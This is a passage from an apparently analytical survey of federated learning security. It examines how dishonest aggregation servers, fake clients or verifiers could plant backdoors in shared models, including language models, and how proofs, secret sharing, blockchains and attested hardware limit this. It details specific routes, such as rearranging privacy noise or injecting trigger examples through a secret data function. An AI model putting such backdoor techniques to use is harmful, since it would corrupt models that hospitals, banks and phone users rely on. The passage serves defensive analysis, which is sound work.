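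Checking a plain sum is feasible for large language models, but proving robust aggregation is feasible only if the clients train just a small adapter. With 100 clients, an adapter with 40 million parameters would need about an hour of checking and 1.3 gigabytes of commitments from each client. The rest of the model stays frozen, so clients only have to compare its fingerprint.

Zhou's *PRoVeFL* (2026) reduces the overhead in another way, by adding a second server. The two servers check each other's work, and if the check fails, an honest server withholds its share of the decrypted result.

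### What a correct proof leaves open

A valid proof covers only one step, from the clients' inputs to the new model. If the starting model already contains a backdoor, honest clients' updated models will contain it too, and every later proof will still be valid. Zhou notes that this problem has received little attention, and has clients generate random starting values from two seeds, one from each server, so that neither server can choose the values unless the two collude. For a pretrained model, Zhou suggests downloading it from a trusted public source, which means trusting the publisher instead.

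The proof is also only as trustworthy as the list of eligible clients, each of which may submit one signed input. A group of hospitals can draw up the list together, but with phones, usually only the operator knows the devices. Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest anonymous signatures, with keys issued by a group manager. If the server's operator takes on that role, it can register as many fake clients as it likes. Once the fake clients outnumber the real ones, they determine the reference's direction, and the server can reject the honest updates while still producing a valid proof.

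Even with real clients, the filter may accept an update that contains a backdoor, and more proofs would help only partly. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how clients could also prove their identity, the integrity of their data, and that they followed the prescribed training procedure. But a client that followed the procedure on data full of triggers could truthfully prove all three.

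Finally, the model that people install has to be the one covered by the server's proof. Zhu and colleagues' server would fail this test because its fine-tuned model's parameters wouldn't match the committed average. A client that took part in the last round can check this directly, but a hospital that joins later has to compare its copy with the public record.

Any legitimate change to the average, such as adding noise or compressing it to fit on a phone, also needs its own proof, unless the clients make the change themselves. An operator that wanted to plant a backdoor could call its fine-tuning a routine safety step and prove that it used a particular dataset. The clients would then have to inspect that dataset, as they would FLTrust's root dataset.

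## Dividing trust among several servers, or using none

A proof lets clients check a single server, but for a large model it can take hours, and the server often still reads every update. Another approach is to prevent any party from producing the next model alone. Two or three servers can each hold part of every update, several servers can each keep a full copy of the model, or the clients can train the model without a server. All these arrangements depend on the parties being independent, which cryptography can't establish.

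### Splitting an update between two servers

In secret sharing, a client splits each number $x$ into two random-looking parts, called shares. It picks the first share $s_1$ at random and chooses the second so that the two add up to $x$, in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed size $L$:

$$s_2 = x - s_1 \bmod L$$

Suppose $L$ is 100 and three clients hold the values 3, 5 and 9.

| | Value | Share for server A | Share for server B |
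|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 3 | 62 | 41 |
| Client 2 | 5 | 90 | 15 |
| Client 3 | 9 | 27 | 82 |
| Sum (last two digits) | 17 | 79 | 38 |

Server A sees 62, 90 and 27, and can learn nothing about the clients' values from them. Each server adds up its own column modulo 100, and the servers exchange their sums. The sums are 79 and 38, which add up to 117, so the total is 17 modulo 100. The clients don't need to agree on masks with each other, so if one drops out, there are no leftover masks to remove.

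This arithmetic doesn't stop a dishonest server from changing the result. If server A reports 82 instead of 79, the total becomes 20 and the mean rises by 1. Server A can do this without knowing any of the updates. To plant a backdoor that requires a change $b$ in the mean of $n$ updates, it adds $n \cdot b$ to its own sum. If it waits for server B's sum before sending its own, it can choose the total. For example, if server B sends 38, server A can report 87 to make the total 25. It can also leave out some clients or refuse to send a sum.

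### ELSA guarantees privacy but not the result

*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a two-server protocol that also rejects updates longer than a set limit. The servers exchange messages to measure each update's length without seeing the update, and a dishonest server could alter its messages to learn about the client's data.

To prevent this, the client supplies the random numbers the servers use. It can then compute every message the servers should exchange about its update, and it sends both servers a fingerprint of those messages. If the actual messages don't match the fingerprint, the honest server stops processing that update.

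The final addition has no such check, because it combines all clients' shares and no single client can predict the result. Rathee and colleagues accept this because an error added at that stage doesn't reveal anyone's data. If one server is malicious, their protocol guarantees privacy but neither the correct total nor the length limit. A client worried about backdoors is therefore hardly better off than with a single server.

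A malicious server can also use the fingerprint check to exclude clients. If it sends a wrong message about a client's update, the honest server will drop that client. The honest server aborts the round if too few clients remain, but with a minimum of 80 out of 100, the malicious server could still remove 20 honest clients of its choice.

With 48 clients and a model of 818,000 parameters, a round took 18 seconds and used 12 gigabytes of data. Protecting privacy against a malicious server, rather than one that only observes, added 7% to 25% to the running time.

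### Two servers that check each other

*PRoVeFL*, which Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues published in July 2026, adds a check on the servers' calculations. The clients encrypt their updates in a way that lets the servers calculate with the encrypted numbers, and every server must take part in decryption. The servers jointly create an encrypted random number that none of them knows, and each client multiplies its update by this number before sending it. Suppose the number is 7 and two clients hold 1.0 and 9.0 for some parameter. The servers decrypt only the multiplied difference, −56. Its sign shows which value is larger, so the servers can sort the values and compute a trimmed mean. Krum works similarly, because multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change which is smallest. The framework also runs FLTrust.

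Each of the two servers handles half of the parameters and publishes its results, which the other server checks against the clients' commitments. If a check fails, the honest server stops the round. This works with any number of servers as long as one is honest.

However, any one server can halt training by refusing to decrypt, so adding servers makes undetected tampering harder but lets more parties stop training. *PRoVeFL* mentions an alternative called TAPFed, in which a set number of servers can finish without the rest, but the same number could collude to read the updates.

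The published running times overstate *PRoVeFL*'s advantage over ELSA. With 818,000 parameters, *PRoVeFL* took about one second and ELSA took 18, but *PRoVeFL* ran on a single machine, while ELSA ran on servers in two US states. The direct comparisons also use only a simple limit on the size of updates, not Krum or the trimmed mean. A table of data volumes lists 18.1 gigabytes for ELSA at this size, but that number repeats its running time in seconds. Rathee and colleagues measured 12 gigabytes.

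Krum is much more demanding, requiring 13 gigabytes of communication with 100 clients and only 100,000 parameters. The checks could also take much longer than the paper suggests, because the protocol checks every pair of clients separately. The paper counts one pairing, a fairly slow cryptographic operation, per parameter and concludes that the work doesn't depend on the number of clients. But 100 clients form 4,950 pairs, so each server would need about 250 million pairings to check the other's 50,000 parameters. At a millisecond each, that would take almost three days on one processor core, unless the servers find a way to combine the checks.

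Another weakness is that the commitments can reveal clients' updates. A client commits to a parameter $u$ by publishing $g^u$, without the extra random number that a Pedersen commitment includes. If the client rounds its parameters to 16 bits, $u$ has only 65,536 possible values, so anyone can compute the commitment for each value and see which one matches the client's. The paper relies on $g^u$ being hard to reverse, which is true only if $u$ has an enormous number of possible values. A dishonest server could use the revealed updates to make a backdoored model perform better on ordinary inputs.

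*PRoVeFL* also includes tests with up to 40% malicious clients, some of whom tried to plant a backdoor. The model's accuracy stayed near 90%, but a backdoor does not normally reduce accuracy, and the tests did not measure the attack success rate.

#### A cheaper check with a shared secret

Zhou proposed a lighter two-server scheme in May 2026. One server adds up the updates, and the other adds up short tags, one number per client. Each tag is the inner product of the client's update and a test vector, as in EIFL, but here the clients know the test vector in advance and the servers don't. Each server supplies half of the key that generates the test vector. The servers also never see the new model. A server that alters the total without knowing the test vector has about a one in $10^{18}$ chance of passing the check.

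All clients share the key, which is the weak point. In the EIFL example, the correct sum was (4, 3) and the test vector was (7, 2). A server that had this vector could add (2, −7) to the sum, and the tag would stay the same because 7 × 2 − 2 × 7 = 0. In a model with thousands of parameters, the server could add a backdoor and cancel its effect on the tag with tiny changes to other parameters.

Zhou assumes that servers and clients don't collude, but a server's operator can get around this by enrolling one simulated client. Every new client receives both halves of the key when it joins, so the operator can then forge any later result. The simulated client doesn't have to upload anything false.

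A server can also drop clients without being detected. The servers exchange lists of the clients they have heard from and process only those on both lists. If one server leaves a client off its list, that client is excluded and the tags still match.

With 1,000 clients and 20,000 parameters, each client needed 18 milliseconds and the two servers together needed about 0.65 seconds. The time to make and check tags grows in proportion to the model's size, so a model with a billion parameters would take each client about 15 minutes, roughly as long as EIFL's check.

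### Three servers with overlapping shares

With a third server, two servers can hold a copy of each share. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) uses this in a system called Clover, which tolerates one malicious server as long as no two collude. To save bandwidth, the clients send only the largest entries of their updates, and the servers restore these to the right positions without learning what they are. Each client attaches a secret check value that exposes tampering at this stage.

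To see how the servers protect the total, suppose it is 17 and is split into the shares 50, 30 and 37, which add up to 17 if we again keep only the last two digits. Server A holds 50 and 30, server B holds 30 and 37, and server C holds 37 and 50. To compute the total, A gets its missing share from B, B from C, and C from A. If B sends 38 instead of 37, A gets a total of 18, but C already has the correct 37 and gets 17. Each server then computes the new model, and the servers compare hashes of their results. The hashes differ, so they abort.

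They can't rely on a majority vote. B knows what it sent, so it can also report the hash for 18. A and B would then outvote C, the only server with the correct result. One malicious server can therefore stop a round but can't get the honest servers to accept an altered sum of updates.

Even so, a malicious server in Clover could plant a backdoor. Each server adds random noise to the total to protect privacy, and a malicious one could choose harmful noise instead. The servers therefore test whether each other's noise has the right distribution. Xu and colleagues conclude that any manipulation that passes must be insignificant, but the test measures only how often each value occurs, not which parameter receives it. Reordering the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, for example, would not change the result. A malicious server could therefore draw ordinary noise and rearrange it, giving the large positive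 values to parameters that the backdoor needs to increase and the large negative values to those it needs to reduce.

A server that rearranged its noise could have a large effect on the model. In the experiments on handwritten digits, ten clients took part in each round and each could send an update of length at most 0.1, so their sum had a length of at most 1. The noise from one server, spread over 431,080 parameters, had a length of about 37. The effects of random noise this large mostly cancel out, but rearranged noise would push the model in the server's chosen direction. Nobody seems to have tried this attack. To prevent it, the servers could generate the noise jointly, which Xu and colleagues rejected as too slow, or shuffle each other's noise before adding it.

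With all checks on, a round took about 28 seconds for the digit model and 11 minutes for an image classifier with 11.2 million parameters. Without protection against a malicious server, a round took 8 seconds and 3 minutes, respectively.

| Protocol | Collusion that breaks it | What one dishonest server can still do | Measured time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathee and colleagues (ELSA) | Both servers | Change the total, drop some clients, stop the round | 18 seconds for 818,000 parameters |
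| *PRoVeFL* | All servers | Stop the round | 1 second for 818,000 parameters, with only a size limit |
| Zhou | Both servers, or one server and any client | Drop clients, stop the round | 0.7 seconds for 20,000 parameters |
| Xu and colleagues (Clover) | Any two of three servers | Rearrange its noise, stop the round | 11 minutes for 11.2 million parameters |

In all four systems, the clients also have to check that they install the model the servers agreed on. With Clover, a client can ask all three servers for a fingerprint of the model. If two match, at least one comes from an honest server. With two servers, a client that gets different answers knows that something is wrong but not which server to believe.

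### Whether the servers are really independent

None of these guarantees holds if one company controls all the servers, because it could combine the shares, read every update and release any model it liked. In ELSA, the application developer is responsible for setting up the two servers, so the party clients have most reason to distrust chooses who oversees it. The developer usually also writes the client software, and could make it send both shares to the same place.

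Rathee and colleagues ran both servers in their tests on Amazon's cloud, one in Ohio and one in Virginia. This is a sensible way to measure speed, but a commercial service built the same way might have a single account with access to both machines.

Zhou suggests using two cloud providers, two administrative bodies, or servers in different regions or countries, and expects contracts and conflicting interests to prevent collusion. Only the use of separate administrative bodies directly addresses who controls the servers. A company that rents machines from two cloud providers still has the passwords to both, and moving a server abroad doesn't change who runs it. Even separate operators may install software from the same developer, and one malicious update could then compromise both servers.

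*Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning* argues that two or more non-colluding aggregators may be unrealistic in most cases, and proposes protocols with only one. Hospitals or competing banks are in a better position, because each can run a server with its own staff and has a reason to watch the others. But in Zhou's scheme, a hospital that both runs a server and contributes data would know the secret test vector and could forge the result. The group would need a different protocol or a server operator that doesn't take part in training.

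Phone users can't set up their own servers, so they have to rely on institutions. Rathee and colleagues list Firefox's usage statistics and the analytics for COVID-19 exposure notifications among the real deployments of divided trust. Both collect statistics, which is simpler than training a shared model.

### Several full copies of the server

A system can also run several complete servers instead of splitting the updates among them. Each server receives the clients' updates and computes the next model, and the clients combine the results with a robust rule such as the median. If three servers send the values 4.4, 4.4 and 9.0 for a parameter, the median is 4.4, so the dishonest server's 9.0 has no effect. Training can also continue when a server fails or refuses to answer, which most of the secret-sharing protocols above don't allow.

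If $f$ of the $n$ servers may be dishonest and every answer arrives, $n$ must be at least $2f + 1$ so that an honest majority can outvote the dishonest servers.

When messages can take arbitrarily long, the requirement is stricter. A client can't tell a slow honest server from a dishonest one that never answers, so it has to continue after $n - f$ answers. The missing answers might all come from honest servers, in which case $f$ of those received are dishonest and only $n - 2f$ are honest. The honest ones are still in the majority if

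$$n - 2f > f, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n > 3f$$

With three servers, one of them dishonest, a client might have to choose between two answers, 4.4 and 9.0, without knowing which is right. With a fourth server, it can wait for three answers, at least two of them honest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (2020) that training can succeed under these conditions even if up to about a third of the servers are dishonest, and that no method can tolerate more.

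Their servers don't necessarily process the same updates in each round, so even the honest servers' copies of the model drift apart. To limit this, the servers regularly take medians of one another's models. But while the copies differ, a dishonest server can influence the median. If two honest servers send 4.39 and 4.41 for a parameter, a dishonest third can make the median any number in between. A shift of up to 0.02 in one parameter is harmless, but the server can choose a shift for each of ten million parameters. Attackers exploited the same weakness in median of means. The theorem guarantees that training converges, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor.

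If all honest servers processed the same updates in the same way, their models would be identical, and a client could accept the model sent by most servers. The servers would first have to agree on the list of updates. Replication also gives every server access to every update, so clients' data could leak from each additional server. As with secret sharing, four copies run by one company count as one server because the company controls them all.

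### Replacing the server with a blockchain

A blockchain provides the agreement that replicated servers need. On networks such as Ethereum, the computers that maintain the record also run programs called smart contracts, whose code anyone can read and nobody can change. *FedBlock* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) puts the aggregation into such a contract. Clients train on their own machines and submit their models. Once a set number have arrived, the contract averages them and stores the result.

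This prevents the server from tampering with the average. The contract also stores a hash of the current model, so clients can download the model from elsewhere and check that they have the right one. As a result, no operator can send different models to different clients or secretly train the model further before releasing it, as Zhu and colleagues' server did.

Nguyen and colleagues go further and say that attacks by the server no longer exist. That is true of the averaging, but whoever writes the contract, chooses the starting model or supplies the client software could still attack. The blockchain also has to be independent. A large public network has many operators, but a company that runs all the computers of a private blockchain can rewrite the record.

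#### Verifiers and trust scores

*FedBlock* also needs a defence against malicious clients. Volunteers called verifiers download the submitted models, test them, and give each client a score of 0 (malicious), ½ (unsure) or 1 (benign). The contract keeps a running average $S_i$ of client $i$'s scores. After the $t$-th score, $s_i$, it becomes

$$S_i \leftarrow \frac{(t-1)\,S_i + s_i}{t}$$

The contract then weights each client's model by this trust score and the size of the client's dataset. Nguyen and colleagues report that the system resists backdoors planted by clients about as well as defences that rely on a server do.

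But the formula gives too much weight to an attacker that behaves well at first. If a client earns nine scores of 1 and then submits a backdoored model, its trust score is still 0.9 after a verifier catches it, so the model enters the average at nine tenths of its normal weight. New clients start with a score of 1, so an untested client's model counts in full, and an attacker with a bad record could return under a new name.

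Anyone can become a verifier, so an attacker can register under many fake identities. If an attacker controls seven of ten verifiers, it can give its own client an average of 0.7 even when the other three recognise the backdoor, and it can mark honest clients as malicious. To prevent this, the system would need to limit who can register, for example by requiring a deposit or proof of identity. A group of hospitals could agree on a list of members, but then whoever maintains the list has some of the power the server used to have.

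#### Cost and privacy

Storing and changing data on a public blockchain is expensive, and *FedBlock* keeps several clients' models there along with the shared one. An image classifier with 11.2 million parameters takes up about 45 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. If the contract averages ten models at a time, it has to hold 11 including the shared one. That is almost 500 megabytes, which every computer with a full copy of the blockchain has to store. For a language model with eight billion parameters, the total would be about 350 gigabytes.

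The verifiers can also see the clients' models, and on a public blockchain, so can everyone else. An outsider could use them to recover words from the training data, which previously only the server could do. The outsider couldn't change the shared model directly, but could use the words to prepare a more convincing backdoor and submit it as a client.

### Training from peer to peer

Clients can also exchange models directly. In a simple version, each client trains for a while, receives the current models of a few neighbours, and averages them with its own:

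$$w_i \leftarrow \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, w_j$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1 and are zero for clients that aren't neighbours. Over many rounds, improvements spread through the network and the models become similar.

Nobody in such a network can send one backdoored model to everyone after the last round, so an attacker has to spread the backdoor through its neighbours. But a client with four neighbours gives each a weight of one fifth, so an attacker needs to multiply its change by only five to replace that client's model, compared with 100 in a round with a central server and 100 clients.

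The shape of the network also affects how much influence each participant has. If the others are all connected to one participant but not to each other, the network in effect has a central server again. In less extreme cases, participants with more connections still have more influence than the rest.

Each client can use a robust rule such as the median, but that needs an honest majority in every neighbourhood, not just in the network as a whole. Suppose 100 clients each have four random neighbours and take the median of the five models, including their own. The median fails for a client if at least three of its neighbours are malicious. With 20 malicious clients, this happens to about 2.5% of the honest ones, or two out of 80. An attacker who can choose its neighbours needs only three fake identities next to a particular hospital to take over that hospital's model.

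How clients find their neighbours therefore matters a great deal. If they get addresses from a central directory, its operator can surround any client with simulated neighbours. Hospitals that already know each other can set their connections in advance, but phones generally depend on the directory.

Peers can also jointly compute a robust average on hidden values, so that no neighbour sees another's update or controls the result. *PRoVeFL* describes one such scheme, by Franzese and colleagues, as theoretically sound but of limited use for large-scale training.

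Without a joint calculation, clients never hold identical models, so they can't compare fingerprints or share the work of searching for a backdoor. They also still depend on whoever wrote their software. If they all install the same program and start from the same model, the program's developer can plant a backdoor in every client's model, just as the operator of a central server could.

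## Deployed systems, attested hardware and known software flaws

Google, Apple and Meta have each trained shared models on users' phones through their own servers. Their publications about these systems deal mostly with the privacy of users' data. Users get much less assurance about the model sent back to their phones.

### What operators ask participants to trust

Google's older system for training Gboard, its Android keyboard, relied on internal controls. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes a service run by a separate team, with safeguards that included access lists, code reviews and a rule that more than one person must authorise sensitive actions. Such controls can stop a lone employee, but not the handful of colluding staff whom Boenisch and colleagues considered. Nobody outside Google could check the controls. Google might also compress or otherwise process the final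 model before release, so a difference between the trained model and the installed one would not have been suspicious.

Meta's production system uses protected hardware for only part of the work. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) explains that each phone masks its update by adding random numbers and sends the result to the aggregator. The phone sends the protected hardware only a 16-byte seed, from which a program there can regenerate the random numbers. The program sends the aggregator only the total of these numbers across phones, which the aggregator subtracts from the sum of the masked updates.

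For speed, Meta kept the aggregator that builds the next model outside the protected hardware. Moving a 20-megabyte model from each of 100 phones into the protected memory would take about 650 milliseconds, and the time grows with the number of phones. But an aggregator outside the protected hardware can put anything into the next model. Huba and colleagues, who trained on nearly 100 million devices, assumed an honest-but-curious server, which by definition doesn't tamper with the model.

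Apple's system encrypts updates with new keys in every round and adds noise, but according to *Confidential Federated Computations*, Apple had not published the code that runs on the phone or the server. Apple researchers have also proposed a design that splits each contribution between two servers. In *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis*, Talwar, Jina and colleagues (2023) prove that this design protects privacy if one of the two servers is honest, but warn that if either is dishonest, "the computed aggregate can be arbitrarily corrupted".

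Banks are at an earlier stage. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which staff of NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, BNY, the Royal Bank of Canada and a security firm simulated five banks with artificial payment records. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed frauds and false alarms, the shared model scored 0.903, while models that each bank trained alone averaged 0.643.

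The gain came mostly from types of fraud missing from a bank's own training data, on which the shared model scored above 0.94. This is the best reason for a bank to join, but it also makes the bank dependent on the server. A bank with no examples of a certain fraud can't test whether the model still catches it, so it would struggle to notice a backdoor that lets such payments through.

Roth and colleagues assume that all participants are honest and list this as a limitation. They suggest adding secure aggregation, which seems the wrong remedy, since it hides updates but does not prevent participants from acting dishonestly.

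Some systems put protected hardware on the clients' side instead. Daly and colleagues mention Intel's OpenFL, a framework in which the server can check what code each client ran before accepting its update. This protects the model from dishonest clients.

### How an attested aggregator works

Google's new system goes furthest in letting outsiders check the server. Google first used it for statistics. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) described how it found 3,600 Indonesian words missing from Gboard in two days. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) then reported a production system for studying how people use generative AI. In September 2026, Daly and colleagues described using Google's system to train Gboard's language models.

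The system runs on AMD and Intel processors that can keep a program and its memory out of reach of the machine's owner. It works as follows:

1. **Published code.** Google publishes the source code of the server programs with instructions for building them. The builds are reproducible, which means that anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file, with the same fingerprint. A reviewer can therefore link a fingerprint to code that people can read.
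2. **Attestation.** When a protected machine starts, the processor takes a fingerprint of the first piece of software to load. That software takes a fingerprint of the next layer, and so on up to the application. The processor signs the result with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
3. **Encryption on the phone.** A key service, which itself runs on protected machines, creates the encryption keys. The phone checks the key service's attestation, encrypts its data, and ties the data to an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it.
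4. **Release of keys.** A server that wants to process the data must present its own attestation to the key service. It receives the decryption key only if its software matches the access policy. For training, the policy contains the complete training program, written in Python, and the fingerprints of the software that runs it.
5. **A public log.** Google signs the key service's software and every access policy, and publishes the signatures in Rekor, an append-only log that an independent non-profit operates. Phones upload nothing without proof that both are in the log.

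The log lets anyone see every program that might ever process the data, without having to inspect phones one at a time to find out which programs they accept. The data also expire. If a key lasts 30 days and collection takes six days, the training program has 24 days to produce results.

Each phone now uploads its encrypted training data once, and the protected machines do all the training. One machine runs the training program and distributes work to others after checking their attestations. For a Japanese model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days, whereas the older system had included 8.5 million devices in 38 days of training. An English model took three weeks instead of two months and performed about as well in a trial with 3.5 million devices per group.

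The change also weakens dishonest clients. A phone that supplies only data can't send the scaled-up updates used in model replacement, because the attested program computes the update and can limit its size.

So far, Google has trained models with up to ten million parameters this way. The language models that Zhu and colleagues backdoored have about 800 times as many. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need protected graphics processors and faster communication between machines.

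### Which powers the server keeps

*Confidential Federated Computations* defines a threat as any use of people's data that they have not approved, which does not cover the quality of the resulting model. Still, because the training program is fixed, the server's operator loses several ways to plant a backdoor. The operator can't secretly skip the averaging step, replace a filter, or add a round of fine-tuning inside the protected program. It also can't send different models to different phones during training, because the phones don't receive any models.

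The operator can still influence the model through what it loads into the program. Daly and colleagues let the operator supply settings and other data at run time without publishing them. *Confidential Federated Computations* gives the model's starting weights as one example. The operator could therefore start with a backdoored model, and every attestation would still be correct.

The operator can also load a secret function that transforms each user's data before training. Google allows this so that companies can keep some of their methods secret. The privacy guarantee holds whatever the function does, as long as it processes each user's data separately. But a dishonest operator could use the function to add examples containing a backdoor trigger to everyone's data.

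The noise that protects privacy wouldn't prevent this, and neither would the limit on each device's influence. In a simplified version of the English model's training, 6,500 devices contribute to a round, each can move the total by at most 1, and the noise in any one direction is typically about 5. This noise is enough to hide a single device's contribution. But if the secret function makes every device push by just 0.01 in the direction of the backdoor, the pushes add up to 65, or 13 times the noise.

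Simulated devices have a similar effect. Google designed the system so that one real user's data stay private even if every other user is fake. But that user would receive a model trained almost entirely on data that the operator invented.

After training, the program sends the finished model to the operator unencrypted. The chain of checks that Daly and colleagues describe extends only from the phone to the training program. An operator could therefore fine-tune the honestly trained model as Zhu and colleagues' server did and release the result.

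| Power of the server | Under Google's attested system |
|---|---|
| Read individual contributions | Removed, if the hardware is secure |
| Depart from the agreed training program | Removed, if the hardware is secure |
| Send different models to different clients during training | Removed, because clients don't train |
| Choose the training program | Remains, but outsiders can read the program |
| Choose the starting model and other run-time inputs | Remains, and the operator can keep them secret |
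| Add simulated devices | Remains |
| Change the model after training | Remains |

#### Who checks the code

Google signs the programs that phones accept. The phones could demand a second signature from an independent auditor, but *Confidential Federated Computations*, last revised in March 2025, says the production system didn't use this option. The log therefore makes a bad program visible but doesn't block it. Someone has to read the code and recognise the problem, and the program may have processed some data by then.

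There is also a lot of code to review. The firmware that starts the machine is small enough for one expert to review in full, but the version for demanding workloads includes a Linux system, and machine-learning libraries add far more code.

Users also have to trust the phone's software, which is supposed to perform the checks. Google publishes the code for these checks, but it is built into apps that may be proprietary and that outsiders can't rebuild to compare. If the company that runs the server also writes the app, it could in principle ship a version that skips the checks.

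A dishonest log operator could show different histories to different readers. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that catching this requires outsiders, such as independent witnesses or readers who compare what they see. Running the log in protected hardware removes the need for these outsiders but adds another dependence on the hardware. In either case, the log covers only what someone enters in it.

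An operator could use the same tools to cover more of the model's history. The access policy could include the fingerprints of the starting model and of every function that the operator loads. The protected program itself could compress the final model, sign its fingerprint and publish it, and phones could refuse to install any other model. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a system that already does part of this for statistics. Phones check both the protected program and the public settings it started with.

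These additions would stop a secret last-minute change, but they wouldn't show that the starting model was free of backdoors, since a fingerprint identifies a model without revealing how it behaves. Cryptographic proofs of aggregation wouldn't show this either, though they don't depend on a trusted processor.

### Physical attacks on protected hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. It uses an interposer, a device that sits between a server's processor and memory and records the traffic between them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs under $1,000, whereas earlier research had cited about $170,000 for such a setup.

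The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory, but the same content at the same location always produces the same encrypted value. Someone who watches the memory traffic can therefore tell when a value repeats, and researchers used this to work out secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's current protection systems. Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared weeks earlier against servers with an older type of memory.

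The most damaging result for federated learning is the theft of attestation keys, which processors use to sign statements about their software. An attacker with such a key can sign a false statement that the approved program is running. If the key service accepted it, the attacker would receive the decryption keys and could run any training program. The researchers obtained some of these keys from fully updated machines, so rejecting outdated software wouldn't have helped. They also used stolen keys to defeat the protection on NVIDIA's graphics processors, the kind of hardware Google may need for larger models.

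The attack requires physical access, as SecurityWeek notes. This rules out most hackers, but not the owner of the data centre. A hospital that rents protected machines from a cloud provider has to trust that the provider's staff won't attach such a device. When Google runs the training in its own data centres, the company users want to check on also has access to the machines.

According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. Google's designers had already excluded physical attacks in *Confidential Federated Computations*, reasoning that such attacks require great sophistication and have no known remedy. The first reason looks weaker now that the equipment costs less than $1,000, though building and using it still takes skill.

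*Confidential Federated Computations* argues that the privacy guarantee fails only if the hardware has a weakness and someone with access exploits it. This is better than trusting the operator's word, because a dishonest employee would have to tamper with a machine in a guarded building as well as change code. But the two conditions aren't independent when the attacker owns the data centre.

#### Protecting privacy when the hardware fails

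Attackers can also learn about the data a program processes from its running time or pattern of memory use. Researchers regularly find new leaks of this kind, and Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect them to find more. Google has therefore added a second layer of protection to its system for statistics.

In this version, phones encrypt their contributions so that the server can add them up without decrypting them. Small committees of other phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total, with noise added. Even someone who could read the protected memory would see no individual's data. Google is using the method to measure how well SafetyCore, an Android system service that supports on-device safety features, detects unwanted content.

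The second layer protects only privacy. Gascón and Raykova still rely on attestation to show that the server runs the protocol correctly. If the hardware's protections failed, individual contributions would stay secret, but a dishonest server could report a wrong total. The method also covers only sums, not model training, though Google is exploring other computations.

### When an intruder takes over the server

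An honest operator can still lose control of its server. In April 2026, NVIDIA fixed three security flaws in FLARE, the federated learning software that Roth and colleagues used in their trial with simulated banks. According to NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026), the flaws could lead to privilege escalation, data tampering, information disclosure and code execution, in which an attacker runs its own programs.

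The most serious flaw was in the part of the Dashboard that manages users and their logins. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026), its entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes how someone without a valid login could bypass the access controls. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. An intruder who controlled user accounts might be able to enrol fake participants, and one who could run code on the aggregating machine could replace the model.

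Another flaw was in how FLARE unpacks incoming data. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 8.8 and warns that a malicious message could lead to code execution. If a participant could send such a message to the server, it could write a backdoor straight into the shared model, whatever aggregation rule the server used, without model replacement or any other trick to get it past the other clients.

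A severity score measures how much damage a flaw allows, not whether anyone has exploited it. Version 2.7.2 of FLARE fixes all three flaws, but each group has to install it, so even a hospital that trusts its partners' intentions depends on how quickly they update their software.

Attested hardware would only partly help. An intruder couldn't replace the approved program without changing its fingerprint. But attestation only identifies the program and doesn't show that it is free of flaws, and any flaw in the approved version would be in every copy. Publishing the code makes such flaws easier to find for both honest reviewers and attackers.

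### Official guidance and the public record

European guidance contains little about dishonest servers. The European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data protection authority issued the *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) for organisations that handle personal data. It warns that updates can reveal personal information and that attackers may look for the weakest link. Its section on integrity covers false training data and tampering with updates on clients' devices or in transit, but not a server that alters the model.

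It recommends defences in which a central server inspects updates for anomalies, asks clients for statistics about their data, and gives some clients' models more weight than others. These make sense against dishonest clients, but they give a dishonest server more information and more ways to favour the updates it wants, which could increase its influence.

The guide also lists better oversight of personal data as a benefit of federated learning. A hospital that keeps its records on its own machines does know more about how others use them, but it gains no similar oversight of the model, which the server sends to every participant.

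Sun, Li, Zhu and their respective colleagues planted their backdoors as research experiments, which can't show how often real operators try this. The public record would also be a poor guide, because clients can't reliably detect a good backdoor. If ten operators had each planted one, and outsiders had an independent 5% chance of exposing each case, the chance that none became public would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

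A lack of reports would be better evidence against crude attacks than against subtle ones. A backdoor that advertised a clinic to thousands of users would probably draw complaints, whereas one that let a few payments through a fraud filter might look like an ordinary mistake. Clients who later suspected a backdoor would also need evidence, and under most current systems they have only the model itself. If the operator had kept signed fingerprints of its starting model, training program and final release, investigators would at least have something to compare.
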